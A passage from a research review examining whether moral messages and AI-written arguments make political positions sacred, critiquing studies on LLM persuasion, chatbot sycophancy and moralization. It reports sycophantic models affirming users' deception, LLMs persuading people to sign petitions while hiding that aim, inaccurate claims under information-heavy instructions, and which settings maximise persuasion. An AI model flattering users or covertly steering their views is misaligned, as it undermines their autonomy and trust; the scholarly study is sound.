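The third experiment also measured compromise in three ways. In the first, as in Ryan's study of Social Security, participants rated two candidates who shared their view, one flexible and one uncompromising. Readers of the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate 0.22 SD more than the control group did and 0.16 SD more than readers of the practical message did.

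Participants also answered a similar question about working with two managers, one uncompromising and one flexible. Readers of the moral message were 0.15 SD more willing than the control group to work with the uncompromising manager. They were also 0.25 SD less willing than readers of the practical message to work with the flexible one.

The last measure was a game with real money. The researchers told participants to expect a negotiation with someone who held the opposite view. Each player picked one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both picked the same one. A player who insisted on their favorite policy risked getting nothing. The opponent's share of the payoff rose in steps from 0 to 100% as the policy became more favorable to them. Readers of the moral message offered their opponents 0.16 SD less than the control group did.

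Moral conviction may not have caused the tougher bargaining, because the moral message also made people more certain and more extreme, and made the issue more important to them. The practical message offers a partial check, since it too made people more certain and more extreme. People who received it offered their opponents only 0.06 SD less than the control group did, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. This hints that the moral content mattered, but the gap between the two messages' effects is about 0.10 SD, too small for an experiment of this size to establish.

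The practical message lowered moral conviction a little, but it did not make people more willing to compromise than the control group on any of the three measures.

None of these measures detects a sacred value. A player who offers an opponent 20% of the payoff instead of 40% is still bargaining. The researchers didn't ask whether any benefit would persuade participants to accept the algorithm. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a rise of 0.22 SD would increase the share of people who refuse every trade from 10% to about 14%, and a rise of 0.55 SD would increase it to about 23%. If that assumption is wrong, the messages may not have increased that share at all.

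The issue probably matters too. Most people haven't spent years arguing about hiring algorithms, so a single message can supply much of what they know. Most voters have already heard the moral case for a higher minimum wage, so another version of it may have less effect. Kodapanakkal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to more politicized issues.

### Is it anger, disgust or something else?

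The moral messages in the second and third experiments made readers angrier than the control group, by 0.32 and 0.37 SD, and more disgusted, by 0.23 and 0.42 SD. The practical messages did neither. People who felt more disgust also had stronger moral convictions in both experiments, while for anger this held only in the second. Kodapanakkal and colleagues rightly treat this analysis as exploratory. They assigned the messages at random but not the emotions, so people may have felt disgusted because they already thought the algorithm was wrong.

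Clifford (2019), in *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes*, came to a similar view from three experiments on the politics of food, another area where public debate was still new. Persuasive messages, particularly those that evoked anger and disgust, made people see the issues in more moral terms. Both emotions seemed to help explain this change, but only anger seemed to explain why the messages also polarized their attitudes.

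Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan later tested this theory in a large experiment with a preregistered analysis plan, trying to provoke the emotions directly and tracking changes in each person's moral conviction. Participants became angrier but not more disgusted, and their moral conviction did not change. This counts against the idea that anger alone is enough to change moral conviction, but it provides almost no evidence about disgust, since participants didn't feel any more of it. The 2012 study by Sheikh and colleagues also failed to support a role for disgust, since Americans who were more easily disgusted did not report more sacred values.

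Moral arguments don't seem to work by making people aware of harm. In the hiring experiments, moral and practical messages both made the technology seem riskier, but only the moral ones raised moral conviction. In the subtitle of their review, *Attitude Moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt also describe moralization as "probably not intuitive or rooted in perceptions of harm".

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Luttrell, Petty and others that merely labeling an attitude as moral makes it stronger. If so, a message could strengthen some readers' existing views by telling them those views are moral, without making anyone angry.

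We have a somewhat better idea of how the practical messages worked. In the third experiment, people who read them thought more about the technology's financial cost (by 0.55 SD), and people who thought more about cost had weaker moral convictions. This may be compatible with the peace-deal experiments, in which money made people with sacred values angrier, because reading that a policy is expensive is different from being offered cash to abandon a principle. The participants also differed, since few Americans are likely to have held a sacred value about hiring software. Talk of costs may help keep a preference from becoming sacred, but be useless or offensive once it has. Nobody has tested this on the same people before and after their preference became sacred.

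### One message or years of them

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes. The exception is Clifford's panel analysis, in which the effect of a single message lasted at least two weeks. That is long enough to matter in the last days of an election campaign, but researchers find that militants' commitments last much longer. Atran reviews a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons, where both convicted jihadists and members of violent gangs had been separated from their groups. The jihadists remained fused with their group and its main value over an average of more than four and a half years, while the gang members became less attached to theirs over a similar period.

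Message length might also matter. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, Van Zant and Moore (2015) compared moral, pragmatic and ambiguous messages and found no difference in how moralized people's views became, possibly because the messages were very short.

Repeated messages could have a larger effect than a single one, but the evidence is indirect. Kraft (2018) analyzed a national election survey in which Americans explained their political views in their own words. People relied more on moral considerations when the media they used contained more moral language. The media may have influenced them, or they may have chosen outlets that matched how they already thought.

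Moral conviction might also be easier to raise than to reverse, since moralized attitudes resist both persuasive arguments and peer pressure, according to research that Luttrell and Togans (2021) summarize. Each moral message could therefore make the next practical one less effective. But the practical messages about hiring software did lower conviction among people who started, on average, above the middle of the scale, so conviction can be reversed at least at that level.

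In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) found that moral arguments against a person's position worked better than nonmoral ones if the person already saw the issue in moral terms, and worse if they didn't. Moral arguments are therefore a poor way to convert opponents who hold an ordinary, tradable preference. It would probably be easier to convince supporters that their view is a matter of principle. For example, a campaigner who wanted more absolutists on the minimum wage would start with people who already want $20.

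We also shouldn't assume that moral rhetoric usually ends in absolutism. In *Morality and Political Communication*, Jung (2026) describes research using party manifestos, surveys and experiments, which found that parties use moral language in broadly similar ways and that it can appeal to values voters share. Many voters expect politicians to talk about right and wrong. People have heard such talk all their lives and are still willing to trade most of their political preferences, so one moral message can't often be enough to make a position sacred for the average listener.

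### What a written message could supply

Text can clearly supply moral arguments, and it can make people angry or disgusted. The best experiments we have also tested these causes, though they measured moral conviction instead of refusal to trade.

A message can create only part of the sense of threat. Sheikh and colleagues measured perceived danger, and a message can change what someone believes about their enemies. But the young Palestinians in the study had grown up in a conflict. A shop worker who reads that employers are plotting to destroy the working class can compare this claim with how his own manager behaves. He may well be more skeptical, unless he already has a grievance for the message to build on.

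Exclusion is harder to judge. The Barcelona experiment made men feel rejected using only a screen and three invented players, so a computer can evidently do this without a real group. But the men experienced the rejection themselves. Reading that society despises people like you might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if it matches something that happened at work that morning. Rejection also had no detectable effect in that experiment on what the men would trade.

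Ritual is the least plausible candidate for a persuasive AI to reproduce. The theory concerns things people do together, repeatedly and often at some personal sacrifice, although a few questions about prayer may have changed how some Americans answered a survey. A message can remind a believer of the mosque or the picket line, but it can't replace years of taking part.

A message also can't easily supply other people who hold the same value. Such a value presumably stays absolute partly because a member of the group who traded it away would face outrage. A voter who decides alone, after reading something persuasive, that $20 an hour is sacred can settle for $17 the following week without anyone noticing. He will find that much harder if his union branch has reached the same conclusion. Just telling people that their side agrees with them may not be a substitute, since the reminders that Sheikh,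 Ginges and Atran gave Palestinians did not detectably raise the already high share with a sacred value.

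## Has AI been shown to make political positions sacred?

People wrote the messages about surveillance and hiring software, so those experiments can't show what happens when an LLM writes the argument. The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, in which Hendricks and colleagues found that short LLM-written arguments made US Democrats and Republicans more willing to fight and die for political positions and to justify violence in their defense. This seems to be partly because people came to see the positions as more absolute. In other experiments, chatbots changed people's moral judgments or made them more certain of their politics, but the researchers did not test whether anyone became unwilling to make trade-offs.

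### What the AI-written arguments did

These findings come from the abstracts of the paper's two versions, a preprint and a later published article. The abstracts don't name the model or the political issues, quote the arguments, describe the control group or the answer scales, or give any effect sizes. An increase of either 0.05 or 0.5 SD would fit their wording.

The two abstracts agree that moral concerns about welfare, rights and fairness predict whether people see a political position as an absolute moral obligation. That is only a correlation. People who already refuse to compromise may reach for the language of rights to justify themselves. The effect of the LLM's arguments is more informative, because researchers can control who reads what, but here the abstracts differ:

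| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 917 | 951 |
| What the arguments appealed to | Universal moral concerns | Individual rights and fairness |
| Seeing a position as absolute | Increased | Increased, which explains part of the effects below |
| Willingness to fight and die, and justification of violence | Increased | Increased |

The published abstract no longer includes welfare in its account of what the arguments did. Perhaps an argument like "workers have a right to a living wage" hardens readers' views and one like "low pay leaves children hungry" does not. That would be a little surprising, because in the surveillance experiment by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, arguments about harm raised moral conviction at least as much as arguments about liberty did. Alternatively, the published abstract may just describe more precisely the arguments that Hendricks and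 colleagues tested. Neither abstract explains the 34 additional participants.

The missing control group matters more than the missing model. If the comparison group read nothing, any argument for the position might have had the same effect, including a practical one about staff turnover. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had some participants read practical arguments instead of moral ones, so they could separate the effect of moral content from the effect of reading an argument.

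We also don't know how many people became absolutists, because "increased perceptions" of absolute value could just mean that many readers moved up a step on a scale.

### Did sacredness cause the support for violence?

The published version attributes part of the rise in support for violence to the rise in sacredness, a pattern called partial mediation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the arguments raised willingness to fight and die by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale and raised sacredness by 0.50 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same text, each extra point of sacredness was associated with 0.20 points more willingness. The analysis would multiply 0.50 by 0.20 and attribute 0.10 points, a third of the total increase in willingness, to sacredness.

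If the researchers chose at random who read the arguments, we can treat the 0.30 and the 0.50 as effects of reading them. But the 0.20 is only a correlation between two survey answers. An argument about rights might make some readers angry, and they might then pick higher numbers on both scales. It might also make readers feel at one with other supporters, and in the studies of gun rights and abortion this feeling of fusion predicted willingness to fight better than sacredness did. Causation could even run the other way, if someone who has just said he would die for an issue concludes that it must be sacred to him.

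Willingness to fight can also change in other ways. When Hamid and colleagues told supporters of an Al Qaeda associate that their community was less willing to fight than they were, the men lowered their ratings of their own willingness about equally for sacred and non-sacred values. An LLM could similarly raise willingness to fight just by implying that many decent people feel strongly about the issue.

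If AI-written text makes people more willing to justify violence, that is concerning whatever the mechanism. As with the peace deals, careless survey answers can't easily explain a difference between randomly chosen groups. But the mechanism matters for whether AI can make positions sacred. If the arguments worked mostly through anger, support for violence might fade as readers calmed down, and they might be as willing to trade as before.

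### Human writers, later surveys and real offers

A comparison with human-written arguments would show whether it matters that an LLM wrote the text. If a campaign volunteer's paragraph on the right to a living wage hardened readers' views just as much, the finding would be about moral arguments in general, and AI would matter because it can produce them in huge numbers at almost no cost. I expect this result because the human-written messages about hiring software also raised moral conviction. A larger effect from the LLM would be more worrying, because AI could then harden the views of people whom human campaigners had failed to move.

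A second survey some weeks later would show whether the change lasts. People who have just read three sentences about rights still have rights in mind when they answer the next question, but by the next morning they may think about the minimum wage as they did before.

The most useful addition would be a test with real money. Martel and colleagues note that some researchers measure sacredness with a single question about refusing material benefits. People can answer "never" to such a question without giving anything up, and participants in the study by Berns and colleagues sold more of their positions for real money than their hypothetical answers had implied. To use the same method here, researchers could show an LLM's argument to half of the participants, offer everyone money to sign a statement against the position, and compare how many people in each half refuse to sign at any price.

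Such a test would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of absolutists from 10% to 14%, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Hendricks and colleagues had 951 people in total, across two studies.

### Chatbots that reason from rules or outcomes

An LLM might also make people think in more absolute terms without arguing about politics. People with protected values tend to follow rules about which actions are allowed and to pay less attention to results. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation can strengthen this kind of reasoning. The researchers built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the most overall well-being.

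In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall outcome, so rules and outcomes point to different answers. In the other ten, a similar act does not pay off, and both ways of reasoning reject it. Let *I* be the share of acts a person rejects in the first set, and *C* the share in the second. The scoring method, which Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013, estimates two separate inclinations:

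outcome-based inclination *U* = *C* − *I*

rule-based inclination *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer a fraction *U* of the time, so rules can make a difference only in the remaining 1 − *U*. Suppose someone rejects 4 of the 10 acts that lead to a better outcome and 8 of the 10 that don't. Her outcome-based inclination, *U*, is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and her rule-based inclination, *D*, is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If she rejects one more act of each kind after talking to the chatbot, *U* stays at 0.4 and *D* rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If she instead rejects only one more of the acts that lead to a better outcome, *U* falls to 0.3 and *D* rises only to about 0.71. Simply counting how many of those acts she rejects would give 5 out of 10 in both cases.

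Lyu and colleagues report the scores in standardized form, with zero close to the average. The rule-based scores changed as follows:

| Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Argued from outcomes | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The gap between the groups was 0.90 SD right after the conversations and 0.53 SD two weeks later. The study had no neutral group, so the gap compares people whom the researchers pushed in opposite directions. This doesn't matter much for rule-based reasoning, because nearly all of the movement was among people who talked to the rule-based chatbot. They kept about 70% of their initial increase.

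A bigger problem is that participants discussed the same 20 dilemmas that made up the test. If a chatbot convinces someone that a particular sacrifice is wrong, she may remember that conclusion two weeks later without having become more rule-minded in general. A high score also doesn't show that a person has any sacred values, since she may refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to do it to save a million.

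### From dilemmas to policies

The second study tested whether the effect carried over to politics. It included 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 SD higher on rule-based inclination and 0.75 SD lower on outcome-based inclination. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based inclination by 0.67 SD but didn't detectably lower rule-based inclination.

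All the participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated their agreement with each and their likelihood of voting for it from 1 to 7. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based inclination, which was associated with less support for the policies. The chatbot's indirect effect on agreement, through this inclination, was −0.52 points for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion, −0.44 for mandatory vaccination and −0.31 for letting interrogators torture terrorists. The indirect effect was statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the policies and for voting intentions on all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect for any of the policies.

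The list included policies that appeal mostly to the left and others that appeal mostly to the right, so the chatbot did not simply make people more conservative. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in rules worry more about doing something wrong than about failing to do good, and therefore prefer to leave the law as it is. Because the researchers presented every policy as new, we can't tell whether participants disliked the policies or the idea of change. Participants might have been as reluctant to abolish the death penalty as to introduce it.

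These indirect effects have the same weakness as Hendricks and colleagues' mediation result, because Lyu and colleagues did not assign people's inclinations at random. The main text also doesn't report whether people who talked to the rule-based chatbot supported the policies less overall than the control group, and the chatbot could have affected support in other ways that canceled out the indirect effect. Even a clear overall drop would show only that people liked the policies less. Someone who moves from 5 to 4 on mandatory vaccination, for example, has not ruled out a compromise.

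### Moral judgments two weeks later

In a smaller experiment, a chatbot also changed moral judgments for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgment, the average rating on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

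The chatbot argued for strictness when the first rating was below 5 and for leniency when it was above 5. Unusually low or high ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The acts in the neutral condition started with an average rating near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out drift as the explanation, but I would still want to see the result in a larger sample with the direction of persuasion chosen at random.

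This design also limits what we can learn from the study about sacred values. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone already condemned an act strongly, so it never tried to turn a strong judgment into an absolute one.

### When a chatbot argues against someone's values

People might also become more rigid by resisting a chatbot. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report this kind of backfire in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans how they wanted US defense spending to change, on a scale from 1 (a substantial decrease) to 8 (a substantial increase). Participants then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that argued for lower spending, argued for higher spending or stayed neutral. Afterward, they rated their preference again.

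The average preference rose by 0.18 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for an increase and fell by 0.25 points after conversations with the neutral one. The difference of 0.43 points (about 0.4 SD) is statistically significant. The average fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for a decrease, which is not significantly different from the result for the neutral chatbot.

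The study can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of hearing one side of the argument, although Wise and colleagues say that these results show the power of framing alone. They instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism and to "persuasively convince" people in one direction, and they gave the neutral chatbot neither instruction.

The evidence for backfire is weaker still. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more. So did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. The paper also describes eight of those 12 as having chosen a lower spending preference, which makes the count of 12 hard to interpret.

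Wise and colleagues classify 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase as cases of backfire or entrenchment. But those 32 people did not change their ratings, which suggests that the chatbot failed to persuade them, not that it made them more extreme. Only seven of the 62 liberals (11%) moved further away from the chatbot's position, compared with 13% of the liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. The ratings may have missed some hardening, because some of the 32 were already at the bottom of the scale and could not go lower.

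The written comments give a better idea of what hardening might look like. One liberal who already thought the US spent far too much on defense wrote, after talking to the chatbot that agreed, "I feel even more strongly about the idea of reducing spending". That fits the earlier suggestion that it is easier to turn a supporter into an absolutist than to convert an opponent.

### Chatbots that flatter their users

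Chatbots often agree with people without being told to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. The political topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, one that questioned their views, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, the flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased.

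The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a flattering chatbot may harden someone's view of the minimum wage more by listing only the studies that support it than by telling him he is right.

Certainty is a poor indicator of sacredness, though, because people can be certain of a view and still compromise on it. In the hiring experiments, practical arguments made people more certain and more extreme, but also made them see the issue in less moral terms. One-sided facts about costs and jobs might have a similar effect.

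*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring compromise. It found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behavior. In experiments with 2,405 people, one interaction with a flattering model left participants more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that people can also become less likely to apologize.

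This is relevant to politics because an apology is a typical symbolic concession, and such concessions made people with sacred values less hostile to a peace deal. If flattery made political opponents less willing to apologize, it could remove one of the few things that help in disputes over sacred values. But a quarrel with a friend is very different from a dispute over sovereignty, and someone who won't apologize today may not be refusing on principle.

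Several of these experiments show larger effects than an ordinary chatbot would have. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one built to avoid flattery, rather than with no AI. They also note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

Their own study is the strongest evidence against the idea that everyday flattery makes people more extreme. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included supporting public policies, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter them more.

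The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 SD. The extra flattery weakened this effect, but the gap was still not detectably wider than among people who decided alone. The likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Most researchers had not predicted this result. Of the 249 whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected AI advice to push people apart.

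Few people hold sacred values about stock prices, so the experiment mostly tested decisions on which people are open to advice. The average could also hide a small minority whose views hardened, and a small minority might be enough to raise the risk of violence. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot that mostly agrees with its users will make them more extreme.

### Which of the five claims have support?

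The first claim, that AI can make people see an issue in more moral terms, is probably true. Hendricks and colleagues provide the direct evidence. Moral arguments written by psychologists also raise conviction, and there is little reason to expect arguments written by an LLM to differ. The size of the effect on familiar political issues is unclear.

Hendricks and colleagues offer preliminary support at most for the second claim, that people who would have traded now refuse. They report that people saw positions as more absolute, which is more relevant to this claim than certainty or a stricter judgment about nepotism. Evidence that more people turn down a good offer would be much stronger.

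The third claim, that the change lasts, has only indirect support. Lyu and colleagues found changes in moral reasoning that lasted two weeks, which makes it plausible that a conversation could have a lasting effect on a political position too. But their participants had discussed 20 dilemmas at length, and people may respond differently to a paragraph they see on social media.

None of these experiments establishes the fourth claim, about reach in ordinary use, because researchers recruited the participants and chose what the AI would do. On the fifth claim, AI-written arguments have changed what people say about violence, and flattering chatbots have changed what people say about repairing a quarrel. Neither result shows that anyone bargained differently over a political issue or became violent.

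## How strongly does AI persuade, and does it argue from facts or from morals?

Experiments on ordinary political persuasion by AI have had more than 100,000 participants in total, compared with 951 in the two studies by Hendricks and colleagues. These larger experiments show how much a conversation can change people's views on familiar issues and what kinds of argument LLMs use. The kind of argument matters because Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral messages raised people's moral conviction, while practical ones lowered it.

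### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an LLM that argued for it. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

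When the only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can", the LLMs moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. The researchers also tested what makes an LLM more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
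| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Personal information added little persuasive power, despite the common worry that AI will exploit each voter's weaknesses. But the effects of several changes can add up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start.

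A month after the first experiment, much of the effect had faded. People who had talked with GPT-4o kept 3.2 of the original 8.8 points, and people who had only read a 200-word message kept 3.0 of 6.1, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. Short AI-written texts therefore matter more than the immediate effects suggest, since a campaign can distribute them far more easily than it can get voters to chat for nine minutes.

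Much of the persuasion seemed to come from facts, or at least from statements that sounded like facts. The researchers counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that instructions producing more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up its evidence.

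Another instruction was to use moral reframing, which means fitting an argument to the listener's moral values. For example, a chatbot might defend a higher minimum wage to a conservative as a fair reward for hard work. Moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than the plain instruction. It may still have raised their moral conviction, because the hiring experiments showed that a message's effect on opinions poorly predicts its effect on conviction.

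Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than video advertisements typically do. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the US experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not apply to voters who ask a chatbot an ordinary question about the candidates.

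### Newer models and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements and with one another. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two US proposals, one to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and one to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

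In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition proposal by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. The comparison is uneven because the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, four newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by an average of 18.7 points in the direction it argued for, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error around these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. Developers have released stronger models since then.

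Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg's team, which was to use information. It didn't help overall. Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, Gemini somewhat less, and GPT-5 much less. GPT-5 shifted support by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11.0 when told to use information. The gap was largest when GPT-5 argued for the $15 minimum wage, where it raised support among opponents by 28.4 points with the plain instruction and 6.4 with the information instruction.

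This weakens the idea that AI persuades mainly by presenting many facts. Lin and colleagues had found that facts mattered, but they tested this by forbidding the AI to use any. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make an LLM worse at conversation in general. How much facts help probably depends on the model and on what it would have said without an instruction to use them.

### From opinions to petitions

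These experiments measured people's stated views. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments on real petitions about subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants talked for about seven minutes with an LLM instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked with an LLM about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

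To sign, people then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and different instructions.

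The conversations also affected donations. In the first experiment, people gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. These actions took little money or effort, and the researchers were paying people to talk to the AI. Still, a signature with a real name is better evidence of influence than a higher survey score.

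The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions for the LLM. The most effective let it choose freely among all the techniques, and raised signing by 23.7 points. The next most effective were helping people plan when, where and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments (20.6 points). Giving people facts about the issue came last, at 16.2 points, although it was the most effective at changing opinions.

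One set of instructions, which resembled moral framing, told the LLM to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice. This raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, but apparently worked no better than helping people make a plan.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that changing minds and prompting action are distinct processes. They found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The figures also compare conditions rather than individuals, so they don't show that people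 sign petitions they disagree with.

The results on learning are more convincing. In both experiments, conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed more opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signatures were −0.15 and −0.16. If learning mattered as much for action as for opinions, we would expect at least a weak positive correlation with signatures.

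### Why studies of changed minds can miss sacralization

In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked whether the pattern arose just because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not.

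Sacralization would probably start with supporters too, and an average change in opinion could easily hide it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people support the $20 wage and 400 oppose it. A chatbot arguing for the wage moves opponents by 15 points and supporters by 1 point. The average rises by 6.6 points, almost entirely because of the opponents. If 60 of the supporters also began refusing any compromise, the average would still rise by 6.6 points.

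Some experiments can't detect such a change. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. In the first, some supporters did hear arguments for their own side, but those who already strongly agreed couldn't give a higher answer.

The petition results show that AI can influence supporters in ways that opinion scales miss. They don't show that supporters' views became less negotiable, because a person can sign a petition and still be willing to compromise.

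The main outcomes in all these large experiments were agreement, candidate preference, signatures and donations. None of these measures whether participants would still trade their position for something else.

### Moral language in a calm voice

Readers tend to see AI-written political arguments as factual. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested messages from early LLMs on about 4,800 people. The messages were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people, but readers associated them more with facts, logic and a dispassionate voice.

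Word counts, however, suggest that AI uses more moral language than people do. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus with human arguments on the same 56 claims, using a dictionary of words that people associate with moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The AI arguments had an average moral score of 12.09, compared with 9.91 for the human ones. They scored higher than the human ones even when the model had instructions to rely on logical reasoning.

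The study appears to compare 672 AI arguments with 522 human ones, but it may have counted each argument three times, once for each person who read it, because all the word counts in the paper are multiples of three. If so, there were only 224 AI arguments and 174 human ones. The difference in moral scores is probably still too large to be due to chance.

A larger problem is that a dictionary-based count doesn't account for how a writer uses a word. "Protect" counts as moral language in "protect the vulnerable", but it may also count in a sentence about protecting a phone screen. Some differences are harder to dismiss, though. The AI arguments contained "dignity" 60 times and "suffering" 111 times, while the human arguments contained each word 9 times.

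These findings are compatible, because people can make moral arguments calmly. Carrasco-Farré found no difference between AI and human arguments in how positive or negative their language was. A sentence such as "A living wage respects the dignity of every worker" is moral but hardly emotional. If merely labeling an attitude as moral can strengthen it, as earlier research suggests, a calm AI argument could still moralize an issue.

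### What newer models do by default

The best recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had GPT-5.2 read 4,790 conversations from their second experiment and rate the chatbots' use of ten techniques from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). A human assistant checked 100 of the conversations, and the two sets of ratings were positively correlated for every technique. The average ratings for moral appeals and for named sources or numbers were as follows:

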